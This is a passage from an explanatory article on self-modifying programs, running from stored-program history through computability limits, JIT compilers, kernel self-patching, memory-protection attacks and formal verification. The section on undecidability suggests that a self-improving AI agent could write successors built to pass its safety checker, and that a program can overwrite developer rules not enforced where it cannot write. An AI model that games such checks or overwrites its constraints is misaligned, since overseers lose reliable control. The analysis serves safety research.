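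Copeland and Sommaruga agree and add testimony. Von Neumann had read Turing's paper before the war and later gave it to his engineers at Princeton, whose chief, Julian Bigelow, called it "the germinal idea". A colleague, Stanley Frankel, recalled von Neumann saying firmly that the fundamental conception was Turing's. The evidence for the ACE includes documents from the time. The laboratory's director wrote in 1946 that the possibility of the new machine had started from Turing's paper, and in surviving scraps of a draft, Turing works out how to adapt the 1936 tape for a practical computer.

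Eckert and Mauchly have a claim too. Eckert wrote a memo in January 1944 about storing instructions on magnetic disks, though it does not mention changing them. In his introduction to the *First Draft*, William Aspray writes that their group had been considering stored instructions for at least eight months before von Neumann arrived. Von Neumann wrote the report alone, but it drew on long discussions with the others. Herman Goldstine, the Army's administrator for the project, distributed it under von Neumann's name alone. A court later ruled that distributing the report had made the invention public, and Eckert and Mauchly lost their patent claim.

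Haigh and colleagues find few references to Turing's theory in the discussions of people building computers in the 1940s. The *First Draft*, by contrast, served as a model for many projects. It appealed to engineers partly because it made instructions rewritable and partly because its design called for a much simpler machine. ENIAC had almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, while EDSAC had about 3,000 and the first version of the ACE had 800.

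Haigh and colleagues could not find "stored program" in any publication of the 1940s. The earliest use they know of is in an internal IBM proposal from 1949. The team behind it had an experimental computer that could take a program from either a plugboard or electronic memory, and needed a name for the second kind. Historians took up the phrase in the 1970s, while arguing about which computer came first. By then, Haigh and colleagues say, it had too many meanings to be helpful. They propose separate names for the *First Draft*'s style of programming, its arrangement of parts and its choice of hardware.

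Copeland and Sommaruga answer that the pioneers rarely wrote "stored program" because they rarely wrote "program". Turing's term was "instruction table" and von Neumann's was "orders", and both wrote at length about keeping these in memory. They would rather keep the term and divide it into layers. The table below adapts their scheme, starting with two arrangements that do not count as stored programs. (Colossus was a British wartime codebreaking machine.)

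| Where the program is | What the machine can do to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and switches | nothing | Colossus, ENIAC in 1945 |
| Cards or tape | nothing | Analytical Engine, Z3 |
| Fast read-only memory | read any part repeatedly | ENIAC after its conversion |
| Writable memory | change it, though programs need not | the Baby in June 1948 |
| Writable memory | add and remove markers | Turing's universal machine |
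| Writable memory | change the instructions | *First Draft* (addresses only), ACE design |

An idea can exist before the phrase for it appears in print, and Haigh and colleagues themselves quote Mauchly in 1947 listing stored, modifiable instructions among the main features of the new machines. But much of the testimony about Turing's influence on von Neumann dates from decades later, and Copeland and Sommaruga concede that no letter or diary from 1944 or 1945 proves it. Turing was the first to publish the idea of a program held on the same tape as its data, and the *First Draft* did more than any other document to spread a practical design.

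## Does rewriting itself let a program escape its rules or compute more?

A machine's rules should describe everything it will ever do, including any changes it undergoes, so it is hard to see how a program could change them. Turing addressed this puzzle in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, while defending the idea of a machine that learns. He accepted that a complete description of how a machine will react, whatever its history, cannot change over time. But the rules that learning changes, he wrote, are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity".

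The toy machine has both sorts of rules. The instruction in cell 03, "Add cell 20", lasts for one pass through the loop before the program changes it. The rule "If the first digit is 3, add the cell whose address follows" stays the same for as long as the machine runs. The six operation codes and the starting contents of memory determine every change that the program will make to cell 03.

Earlier in the same article, Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, such as a man squeaking when pinched. People can give up rules of conduct but not laws of behaviour, because those are laws of nature. Turing used the distinction to discuss whether people could be machines, but it also applies to programs that rewrite themselves.

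Turing also invited the reader to draw a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, without explaining it. Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws while the Constitution stays the same, which fits his answer well. But Article V of the Constitution sets out how to amend it, and people could use that procedure to change most of Article V itself. The toy machine has nothing similar, because no program can change what the digit 3 means.

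### The level underneath

Hofstadter's answer was much the same. In M. C. Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands*, a left hand and a right hand each draw the other, so neither is the lower level. Escher, who is not in the picture, drew both. In a passage in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*, Hofstadter compares the hands to the symbols in a mind and Escher to the neurons, which he calls the "inviolate substrate" of the tangle above them. Someone who looked only at the symbols would seem to see a "self-programmed object". LMU's notes on his book apply the idea to computers, where programmers can make software do almost anything but the hardware at the bottom is completely fixed.

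A self-modifying program's fixed level is the layer it runs on and does not change. This level need not include all of the hardware. A field-programmable gate array, for example, is a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Bits of memory control its many small lookup tables and switches. A table with four inputs holds sixteen bits, one for each combination of inputs, and changing those bits can turn an AND gate into an OR gate. On some of these chips, a circuit can rewrite part of the configuration while the rest keeps working, so a processor built on one could in principle change what its own ADD instruction does.

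That is an exception to the rule that hardware is fixed, but a lower level of the hardware is still fixed, because a stored bit sets a switch in the same way under every configuration.

Programmers have moved it in software as well. In 1982 Brian Smith at MIT described programs that can modify the interpreters that run them. Matthews (1988), in *Self-modifying code*, a message to an online discussion, calls this work well known and controversial. He also cites a reply by Mitchell Wand and Daniel Friedman, who described Smith's whole tower of interpreters in "non-reflective" terms, without giving any program access to its own interpreter.

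A machine that builds other machines is a harder test. In the late 1940s von Neumann wanted to know how an automaton could make something as complex as itself, as living things do. He imagined an automaton in a large container, where it picks up and joins elementary parts from an unlimited supply floating around it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his design as having a constructor, which builds whatever machine a tape describes, a copier, which duplicates a tape without interpreting it, and a controller. The machine's own tape describes all three components.

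Reproduction begins when the controller starts the copier, which makes two copies of the tape. The constructor uses up one copy as it builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The original controller attaches the other copy to the new machine, then releases that machine. The offspring can reproduce the same way because it has its own tape. The tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, since the copier duplicates it.

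The design also allows for inherited changes. Suppose the tape describes an extra device that plays no part in reproduction. Altering that description gives the offspring a different device, which they pass on to their own offspring. Damaging the description of the copier will probably make the offspring sterile. Von Neumann thought that automata below some critical size could only make simpler ones, while those above it could make machines more complex than themselves. He did not define complexity precisely or give a number for the critical size.

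His automaton can therefore replace every part of its own design, including the parts that do the replacing, but it cannot change the list of elementary parts or how they join. Hofstadter's claim still holds, although the fixed level in a machine like this is close to being the laws of physics.

A fixed level does not restrain a program much by itself. The toy machine's operation codes let a program overwrite any cell in memory. A developer's rule such as "never delete the backups" usually exists only as instructions on the level the program can change, so the program can overwrite them without violating the processor's rules. The developer can prevent this only by enforcing the rule somewhere the program cannot write.

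### The same work from a fixed program

Self-modification adds no computable functions, which are the functions that some program can calculate given enough time and memory. The proof uses an interpreter like Peskin's, written in Matlab, which ran a self-modifying search without changing itself. Building any self-modifying program into such an interpreter as starting data produces a fixed program that gives the same output as the original for every input, and so computes the same function. This also holds for a program that downloads new instructions from the internet, because those instructions are input that the interpreter can receive too.

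Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, treated the point as obvious, covering it in one sentence that began "Of course". He was more interested in whether self-modification gives a program new ways to control the order of its steps, which AI researchers of the time thought might matter for learning. He studied flowcharts in which one instruction can replace another with something already specified in the program. Such a program has only finitely many versions, and his method combines them into one fixed flowchart.

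Suppose one instruction starts as "print 0", and the program switches it between "print 0" and "print 1" after each printing. The fixed flowchart has a box for each form, each leading to the other. In general, the method makes a separate copy of an instruction for each version of the program in which the machine can reach it. The flowchart may become very large, since ten instructions that can each take two forms give up to 1,024 versions of the program.

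Reiter then found a program that no fixed flowchart of this kind can match. It repeats a test, and each time the answer is yes, it adds one more copy of an instruction A to itself. When the answer is no, it runs all the copies and stops. If the answer is yes four times and then no, A runs five times. A fixed flowchart can't keep count of the yes answers, because there could be any number of them and it has only finitely many boxes. An ordinary program would store the count in a memory cell, but Reiter's flowcharts have no such cells, so the growing program uses its own length as a counter.

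Malware writers make programs change their own code as they run to avoid detection. A virus scanner often looks for a signature, a stretch of code that identifies a known virus, so a program that hides its real code until it runs is hard to recognise. This makes it unclear whether "the program" means the disguised code or the hidden code. *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* (Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud-Plantey, 2009) resolves this by giving exact rules for how such a program runs, and shows how to rewrite it as one that does not modify itself. The method is constructive, meaning that it produces the new program rather than only proving that one exists. An analyst can then study code that does not change, though it may be as hard to understand as any other program.

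### What self-modification is worth in speed

An interpreter has to look up whichever cell the interpreted program mentions next, which it does using indirect addressing. In 1964 Elgot and Robinson introduced an abstract model of computers like EDSAC in *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages*. They considered instructions that each involve only a fixed, finite set of cells, which excludes indirect addressing. They proved that programs made of such instructions can do more if they are allowed to change the addresses in their own instructions, as the toy program does to work through its list.

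The loss comes from a missing operation, indirect addressing, so it is consistent with the claim that self-modification adds no computable functions. With indirect addressing, a fixed program can reach every cell. Even without it, if one cell can hold a whole number of any size, a fixed program could pack an entire list into a single number as it read the items in. That would be extremely slow, which leaves the question of how much time self-modification can save.

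Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, compared two idealised computers. One has a fixed program and indirect addressing. The other keeps its program in memory and has no indirect addressing, so its programs have to modify themselves to reach an unlimited number of cells. Each instruction in the second machine takes up two memory cells, one for the operation and one for its address or constant, so the program can replace an address without a carry spoiling the operation.

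Suppose cell 90 contains the number 20, cell 20 contains 5, and the program needs the content of whichever cell number 90 points to. The fixed-program machine has a single instruction for this. The stored-program machine needs five:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| load the constant 0 | the accumulator holds 0 |
| add cell 90 | the accumulator holds 20 |
| store the accumulator in the address part of the last instruction | the last instruction becomes "add cell 20" |
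| load the constant 0 | the accumulator holds 0 |
| add cell 0, now **add cell 20** | the accumulator holds 5 |

Cook and Reckhow let a memory cell hold an integer of any size but counted more time for handling longer numbers, since otherwise a program could do an enormous amount of work in a single step. They proved that any problem either a fixed-program machine or a stored-program machine can solve in a given time, the other can solve in at most a constant multiple of that time. At most six stored-program instructions can replace each instruction of a fixed program. A fixed program can also simulate the stored-program machine by keeping its memory in an array and interpreting its instructions, each in time proportional to the time it takes on the original machine.

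A constant multiple can matter in practice, since a multiple of ten may turn a one-hour job into a ten-hour one. But the multiple stays the same as the input grows, so self-modification cannot make a hopelessly slow method practical. A Turing machine with several tapes has a fixed table and must move along its tapes to find anything. Even so, it needs at most about the square of the self-modifying program's time, if the time counted for each operation grows with the number of digits involved.

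Two years before Cook and Reckhow's article, Juris Hartmanis found functions for which the fastest possible programs on certain stored-program machines must modify themselves. This is consistent with Cook and Reckhow's result because self-modification makes these programs faster by at most a constant factor. Cook and Reckhow describe one of Hartmanis's machines as essentially their own with indirect addressing added and running time measured without regard to the size of numbers. Their theorem also covers that measure of time, and they show that adding indirect addressing speeds programs up by at most a constant factor.

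### How a program can use its own complete text

To write a modified version of itself, a program has to start from its current text. A stored program can read the memory cells it occupies, and a program on a laptop can usually open the file it came from. Both methods depend on the machine or the operating system making the text available. If the program had to carry its own text, that text would apparently have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end.

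In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that anything a program could do if it were given its own text, it can also do without being given it. His recursion theorem, as stated in *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014), is that for any program P that takes two inputs, there is a program Q such that running Q on an input x gives the same result as running P on the text of Q and x.

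The proof uses a routine called FIX, which takes the text of a two-input program and a piece of data, and writes the text of a new program with that data built in as the first input. So running FIX(p, d) on x is the same as running p on d and x. FIX only edits text and always finishes.

1. Write a program R that takes d and x, works out FIX(d, d), and runs P on the result and x.
2. Let r be the text of R, and let Q be FIX(r, r).
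3. Because of the way FIX works, running Q on x is the same as running R on r and x.
4. Because of the way R works, that is the same as running P on FIX(r, r) and x. Since FIX(r, r) is Q, this is what the theorem requires.

If P simply prints its first input, then Q is a program that prints its own text. Programmers call such a program a quine. There is a version in English:

> Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

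Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the same sentence. In the programming language Python, filling in a blank can do the work of FIX:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first part stores the text between the quotation marks in `s`. That text contains a blank, marked `%r`. The expression `s % s` fills the blank with a quoted copy of the text and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The result is the line above, character for character.

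There is no infinite regress because the quoted text has a blank where the quotation should go, and the program fills the blank only when it runs. The program uses the same text both as the pattern and as the material that fills the blank. Von Neumann's automaton also used its tape in two ways, with the constructor following it and the copier duplicating it. Zhang and colleagues match each part of the automaton to a part of a Python quine.

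The simplest thing a program can do with its own text is print it. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) mentions a program that recognises its own text. A program could also change its text and run the result as its successor, or simulate itself for a limited number of steps. Without the limit, the simulation would never end, because each simulated copy would begin by simulating itself.

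Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI systems will need this kind of self-simulation to keep improving themselves without human help. The recursion theorem proves that programs capable of it exist, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not show that any language model is one.

### What no general checker can decide

A program that has its own complete text, or its successor's, may still be unable to determine what that text will do. Watching it run is not enough either. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to use those replies to predict its response to a number they had not tried.

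In 1953, H. Gordon Rice proved that there is also a general limit on what can be learned from reading a program's text. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can take the text of an arbitrary program and always work out, in a finite time, whether the program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of the text itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

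The recursion theorem gives a short proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a gate, an automatic check that decides whether an AI agent may replace itself with a proposed successor. In the paper's simplest case, the present program outputs 0 when its input is 0, and a successor is an improvement if it outputs 1 on the same input. The gate must accept every improvement, reject everything else, and always reach a decision.

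By the recursion theorem, there is a successor that runs the gate on its own text, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a successor that is not an improvement or rejects one that is, so no gate can meet all three requirements. The same argument proves Rice's theorem if we replace the two outputs with any two behaviours, one with the property in question and one without it.

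Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's. They also prove that no search program can do the easier task of finding just one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. The search fails when the list consists of copies of the present program and a single successor that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise. Letting the gate make random choices and err up to a third of the time doesn't help.

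Rice's theorem also applies to programs that never change their instructions, and a fixed interpreter can run the ones that do. Self-modification makes the question of how a program will behave come up repeatedly, because each rewrite produces another program whose behaviour somebody may want to predict.

For some rules, a checker can at least recognise violations. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that decides which AI-written programs may run. The rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. If a program opens the safe after a thousand steps, running it that long proves the violation. But a program that has not opened the safe by then may still do so later.

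His example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still open when his paper appeared in November 2026, is that there is no such number, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. The program passed every test of up to a million steps, but a certificate of its safety would prove the conjecture. Under other rules, even a violation cannot always be proved. If a program must eventually answer every request, for example, someone still waiting cannot in general tell whether the answer is late or will never come.

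A longer rulebook does not remove the problem. Pérez-Acle proves that for any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, there is a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook fails to approve. A time limit does remove the problem, because if a program may run for only an hour, a checker can run it for that hour and see what happens. But a checker that is always right must take nearly the whole hour on some programs, and its answer covers only that hour. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each score higher than the last on a time-limited test, while actual performance gets worse every time.

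The results concern methods that must work for every program, so proofs about particular programs are still possible. Anyone can follow the toy program step by step and prove that it halts with 24 in cell 30. If the Goldbach program stopped its search at one million, a checker could run it to the end. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concludes from Rice's theorem that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a sufficiently general AI is undecidable. That is correct for a checker that has to handle every possible system, but it may still be possible to prove things about a given system or a given successor.

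A gatekeeper can also refuse programs that it cannot analyze. Pérez-Acle shows that it doesn't need to reach a verdict on every program if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list can include or leave out programs that the gatekeeper is free to allow or refuse.

He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that most programs do not run their checker on themselves and then do the opposite. This is less reassuring for an agent that writes its own successors, because it does not write them at random. If it can predict how the checker will respond, it can write a successor that passes.

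## How do today's computers permit self-modifying code, and can it be proved correct?

Few programmers still write loops that edit their own ADD instruction. *ARMv8-A system semantics* (Simner, Flur and colleagues), a mathematical account of how one family of processors fetches instructions, describes small-scale self-modification as rare and rightly discouraged. But computers constantly execute instructions that a program has just written as data. An operating system does this whenever it loads an application, and a browser does it on most web pages that contain a program.

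### Just-in-time compilers

Programs on web pages are usually written in JavaScript and arrive as text. A browser can run the text with an interpreter, but that is slow. In JavaScript, `a + b` adds two numbers but joins two pieces of text, so the interpreter has to check what `a` and `b` are every time it reaches the plus sign.

A browser's just-in-time compiler counts how often each function runs. If a function adds `a` and `b`, for example, and both have been whole numbers on each of its first thousand runs, the compiler writes machine code for that case alone. This code checks that both are still whole numbers, then adds them with a single instruction. If the check fails, the browser goes back to the slower general version.

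The compiler also changes machine code that it wrote earlier. *Caches and Self-Modifying Code* (Bramley, 2013) gives the example of a function that the compiler has moved to a new address, perhaps after improving it. Code that calls the function still contains the old address, so the compiler replaces that address with the new one. EDSAC's programmers modified addresses because they lacked an index register, whereas the compiler does so because it could not know the function's final address when it first wrote the call.

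Most processors now have several cores, which execute instructions independently and at the same time. According to Simner and colleagues, the JavaScript compiler in Google's Chrome browser changes code within a single thread (one sequence of instructions), which is fairly straightforward. This is harder for the compiler for WebAssembly, a more compact language for web pages, because one thread may change code that another is running.

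### A patch to a running kernel

The kernel is the central part of an operating system. It manages memory and hardware and runs until the computer shuts down. The Linux kernel is a single program that runs on many processor models. As it starts up, it replaces some of its general-purpose instructions with alternatives suited to the model it is running on.

The Linux kernel also patches itself later, while other programs depend on it. It has many tracepoints, places where it can record what it is doing to help someone investigate a problem. They are usually off. An ordinary program would use three instructions at each one to load a variable, test it and jump if it is set. The Linux kernel documentation's *Static Keys* describes a faster method. The kernel has a no-op, an instruction that does nothing, at each tracepoint. When someone switches the tracepoint on, the kernel overwrites the no-op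 with a jump to the recording code. Switching a tracepoint on or off is slower this way, but one that is off takes almost no time to run.

The documentation's example adds an optional message to `getppid`, a short kernel function that reports which program started the current one. The three checking instructions take ten bytes, and the no-op takes five. Including padding, the function shrinks from 80 bytes to 64. In a test that made the kernel switch between tasks about 200,000 times, patching reduced the processor's wrong guesses about branches by 12% and the running time by 1.4%.

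On x86 processors, the family made by Intel and AMD, the patch to `getppid` replaces the bytes 0f 1f 44 00 00 with e9 27 00 00 00 (in base 16). The first new byte, e9, means "jump". The other four give the distance, lowest byte first. The distance here is 27 in base 16, or 39, so the processor skips the next 39 bytes.

The danger is that another core may be running `getppid` at that moment. If it fetched the new first byte and the old remaining four, it would get e9 1f 44 00 00, a jump of 17,439 bytes into unrelated code. Linux used to avoid this by stopping all the other cores while one made the change. Kosina, in *x86: Introduce int3 (breakpoint)-based instruction patching*, replaced that method in 2013 with one that lets them continue. It depends on cc, a one-byte instruction called a breakpoint, which interrupts the core and makes it run a separate piece of code, the handler. As Molnar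 (2025), in *x86/alternatives*, sets out the current version, the kernel first writes the breakpoint, then everything except the first byte, and the first byte last:

| | Bytes in memory | What a core does if it arrives now |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0f 1f 44 00 00 | continues with the next instruction |
| After the first write | cc 1f 44 00 00 | runs the handler |
| After the second | cc 27 00 00 00 | runs the handler |
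| After the third | e9 27 00 00 00 | jumps to the extra code |

After each write, the kernel interrupts every core and makes it discard any instructions it has fetched in advance. No core can execute a mixture of old and new bytes, because the breakpoint keeps cores from reaching the other four bytes until they are complete.

The Linux kernel's source code shows that the handler looks up the breakpoint's address in a list of patches in progress and does what the new instruction would have done, which here means continuing at the target of the jump. In Kosina's version, the handler typically skipped the five bytes, as if the no-op were still there. Either behavior is acceptable, because a core that arrives during the change could have arrived slightly earlier or later. Kosina noted that, according to Intel, the kernel could probably do without the interruption after the second write. He kept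 it because Linux also runs on other companies' processors.

In June 2025 Linaro (2025), an organisation that tests Linux, reported that a development version had crashed at a breakpoint. The bytes around the crash looked normal because the kernel had already replaced the breakpoint by the time it printed them. Masami Hiramatsu, a kernel developer, first suspected that a core had run an outdated copy of the code. In another *x86/alternatives* patch, Hiramatsu (2025) explains that the cause was actually a list of addresses in the wrong order. The handler searches this list by repeatedly halving it, which works only if the addresses are sorted. An earlier simplification of the code had let a function for making a single patch add its entry while others were still waiting, which put the entry in the wrong place. The handler then could not find the address, so the kernel treated the breakpoint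 as an error. Hiramatsu fixed the problem by changing one line.

### Stale instructions

His first guess was reasonable, because many processors can run outdated copies of instructions. A cache is a small, fast memory near the core that holds copies of recently used parts of the main memory. Arm processors, which are in almost all phones, have separate caches for data and instructions, so that a core can fetch both at the same time. As Bramley explains, a newly written instruction goes into the data cache, but the core executes only what is in the instruction cache, which may still contain the old instruction.

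Suppose the toy program that adds up 5, 12 and 7 ran on such a processor. On each pass it would raise the instruction in cell 03 by one, and the data cache would hold 321, then 322, then 323. The loop would still end at the right time because the program reads cell 03 as data when it tests for the end. But the instruction cache could hold 320, "add cell 20", throughout. In that case the program would add the first number three times and halt with 15 instead of 24.

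To prevent this, a program on an Arm processor has to follow a fixed sequence after it stores a new instruction:

1. Clean the data cache, which pushes the new instruction out to a level of memory that both caches share.
2. Wait for the cleaning to finish.
3. Invalidate the old copy in the instruction cache, so that the next fetch has to go to the shared level.
4. Wait for that to finish too.
5. Discard any later instructions that the core has already fetched.

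Without the first wait, the core might reorder the steps, and the instruction cache could fetch the old instruction again. Programmers rarely write the sequence themselves, because compilers and operating systems provide a function for it.

The last step affects only the core that performs it, so each of the other cores must discard what it has fetched before it runs the new code (Bramley 2025, a sequel to the earlier article). Arm makes an exception for a short list of instructions, including no-ops and simple jumps. A program may replace one of these with another on the list while a second core is running it, and that core will execute either the old instruction or the new one.

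For instructions not on the list, Arm guarantees very little. Simner and colleagues give the example of changing an ADD into a SUB while another core is executing it. The second core may add or subtract, but it may also end up in any state it could have reached by running any instructions at all with the same privileges.

Even when a replacement is permitted, a core may execute the new instruction and later execute the old one again at the same address. There is no time limit after which the old one is certain to be gone. A just-in-time compiler can tolerate this when it is directing calls to a faster version of a function, because both versions give the same answer, but it must keep the old version in memory while any core might still use it.

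On x86 processors, the hardware handles most of this. QEMU's *target/arm*, a change to a program that imitates one processor on another, contrasts Arm with x86, where a core's own changes to its code take effect without special instructions. The toy program would therefore get 24 on x86. For code that another core will run, Intel's manual prescribes a procedure in which the second core waits for a signal that the new code is complete, then executes an instruction that makes it fetch everything again. Intel also warns that code that modifies other code runs more slowly.

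Arm's manual runs to more than 7,000 pages, but it did not fully specify what a core may do when instructions change. Simner and colleagues worked through the gaps with Arm's engineers, and five of the questions required Arm to make substantial choices that it had not previously considered or documented. The researchers then compared their mathematical model with real processors, using 1,456 automatically generated tests and some written by hand, and found a hardware bug in a Qualcomm device. The processor stays fixed while a self-modifying program changes, but until this work nobody had written down exactly how the processor handles those changes.

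### Writable or executable, but not both

A computer that can execute data can be made to run instructions that an attacker supplies as data. Suppose a program reads a user's name into an area of memory with room for 100 bytes and does not check the length. An attacker sends a longer "name" that contains machine instructions. The extra bytes run past the end of the area and overwrite a return address, which is nearby because the return stack is kept among the data. The attacker makes the new address point to the start of the name. When the subroutine finishes, the processor jumps there and executes the attacker's instructions.

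Most operating systems now prevent this with a rule called W^X ("write xor execute"). They divide memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and mark each page as writable or executable but not both. The processor enforces the marks. In the example, the name is in a writable page, so the processor will not execute it.

W^X does not stop an attacker from overwriting the return address. In 2007 Hovav Shacham showed that an attacker can make a program do almost anything by chaining together fragments of its own code, each ending in a return. This technique, called return-oriented programming, needs no new instructions, so W^X alone cannot prevent it.

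A just-in-time compiler needs an exception to the rule because it writes instructions and then runs them. It can write to a page while the page is writable and then ask the operating system to make it executable instead. That takes time, and it causes problems if another thread is running code on the same page. Some compilers therefore give the same memory two addresses, one for writing and one for executing. QEMU's developers describe this as a common way to work under W^X. An attacker who finds the writable address can still change the code.

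The Linux kernel is stricter when it patches its own code, which is normally read-only. To change a few bytes, the kernel creates a temporary writable address for them. Only the core making the change can use this address, and the kernel turns off interrupts on that core so that faulty code elsewhere cannot misuse it. After writing, the kernel removes the address and compares the result with what it meant to write, deliberately crashing if they differ.

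Attackers can also get the compiler to write their instructions for them. Dionysus Blazakis demonstrated this in 2010 with a technique called JIT spraying. On x86, the instruction that loads the constant 3c909090 consists of the bytes b8 90 90 90 3c. If the processor starts at the second byte, it reads each 90 as a complete one-byte no-op. An attacker can put a series of chosen constants into an innocent-looking program, wait for the compiler to turn them into machine code, and use a separate bug to jump into the middle of an instruction. The attack works even though the compiler has followed the rule and the page is not writable when the attack begins. Many compilers now scramble constants with a random number so that the attacker cannot predict the bytes.

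### Languages that expose their own interpreter

Some programming languages let a program change both its instructions and how they are interpreted. The most far-reaching is 3-Lisp, which Brian Smith described in his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982). 3-Lisp is a version of Lisp, a language whose programs are lists, the same structures they use for data.

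In 3-Lisp, an interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs the program, a second such interpreter runs the first, and so on without end. *3-lisp*, a short guide to the language, explains that a programmer can write reflective procedures, which run as part of the interpreter, one level above the code that calls them. Each receives the text of its arguments, a table of the caller's variables and their current values, and a description of what the interpreter was about to do next.

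Suppose a programmer wants a procedure `choose(test, a, b)` that runs `a` if the test succeeds and `b` if it fails. An ordinary procedure would not work, because the interpreter evaluates all the arguments before the procedure starts. If `a` saves a file and `b` deletes it, both would happen. A reflective procedure receives `a` and `b` as text, so it can evaluate the test first and then evaluate only `a` or only `b`. Another reflective procedure could print all the caller's variables to help find a bug, or abandon the rest of the calculation.

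No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but nearly all of the levels do exactly the same thing. An implementation can therefore run the program on one ordinary interpreter, which is the fixed level, and create the next level only when a reflective procedure requires it.

Giving programs this much access to themselves makes it harder to reason about them. Mitchell Wand proved an extreme version of this in *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial* (1998). A fexpr is a procedure that receives the text of its arguments, as `choose` does. Wand asked which expressions are interchangeable, meaning that swapping one for the other never changes the result of any surrounding program. In an ordinary language, `2 + 3` and `5` are interchangeable, and a compiler can replace the first with the second to save time. But a fexpr can count the symbols in its argument, getting three for `2 + 3` and one for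 `5`, so the replacement changes the answer.

Wand's proof concerns a very small language, the lambda calculus, with one added operation that lets a program examine the text of an expression. If two expressions differ in anything other than the names of their local variables, some program can take both apart until it reaches the difference and then return different results, so the two are not interchangeable. "The function that takes x and returns x" is interchangeable with "the function that takes y and returns y" because only the variable's name differs.

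The theorem is about replacements that are safe everywhere, so a compiler can still replace `2 + 3` with `5` if it can establish that no fexpr will receive that expression. A language designer can also make many of the usual replacements safe again by separating text that a program holds as data from calculations in progress, and letting fexprs take apart only the text. Machine code has a similar problem, since a program that reads its own instructions as numbers may give a different answer after an optimiser replaces one with an equivalent instruction.

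### Proofs about code that changes

Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. The usual way of writing them goes back to Tony Hoare, who in 1969 proposed describing each piece of a program by what is true before and after it runs. For example, if the total is 5 and cell 21 contains 12, then the total is 17 after the instruction "add cell 21". A proof about a whole program links many such statements.

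Hoare's method assumes that a program's text doesn't change. It fails at cell 03 of the toy program, because no single statement about the instruction there is true on every pass. *Certified self-modifying code* (Cai, Shao and Vaynberg, 2007) drops the assumption that code stays the same. Its system treats instructions as part of memory, so the statements that describe memory also describe the code.

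Their approach, applied to the toy program, requires one statement that is true whenever the processor reaches cell 02: for some k equal to 0, 1 or 2, cell 03 contains 320 + k and cell 30 contains the sum of the first k numbers in the list. This is true at the start, when k is 0. Each pass adds the number in cell 20 + k to the total and raises cell 03 by one, so the statement is true again with k one higher. On the pass that begins with k = 2, the program adds the last number and halts with the full sum.

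The proof depends on cell 03 containing 320 at the start. On the second run the cell starts at 323, so the proof does not apply, and the program gives the wrong answer of 40.

Such proofs could become unmanageable, since any store instruction might change any part of the program. Cai and colleagues limit the problem with separation logic, a method of dividing memory into parts that do not overlap. If a routine uses only some cells, a proof about it remains valid whatever the other cells contain. The cells a routine uses here include those that hold its own instructions, so two routines are independent only if neither can write over the other's code or data.

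One of Cai and colleagues' examples is a boot loader, the small program that starts an operating system. When someone switches on a traditional PC, built-in software copies the loader from the disk into memory and jumps to it. The loader then does the same with the kernel. An ordinary proof cannot start, because the kernel's code is not yet in memory when the loader begins running. If code is treated as data, the proof can begin by stating what is on the disk. It must then show that the loader copies those bytes to the right place and that everything the kernel relies on is true when the loader jumps. Cai and colleagues checked their proofs with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof, and the examples run on ordinary hardware or a standard simulator.

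### Verified just-in-time compilers

Nobody can check a just-in-time compiler's output in advance, because it depends on programs that users have not written yet. A proof has to show that the compiler produces correct code for every program it might receive. Myreen (2010), in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, proved this for a small language. He believed it was the first such proof based on a realistic description of self-modifying x86 code. That description includes an instruction cache, so the proof has to account for instructions that may be stale. One version of his compiler generates all the machine code at once, and another generates each part only when the program needs it.

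Myreen and Jared Davis then built a much larger system, software that runs Lisp programs and includes a just-in-time compiler, and verified all 7,500 lines of its machine code (*A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover*, 2011). It can run a proof checker called Milawa, and it completed a four-gigabyte Milawa proof.

Both projects started from scratch, whereas *Specification and verification in the field* (Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues, 2020) applied proof to compilers that millions of computers were already using. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. These programs are in a simple instruction code called BPF, and the kernel checks that each one is safe and then compiles it. If the compiler has a bug, a program that passed the check may do something quite different, with the kernel's full privileges.

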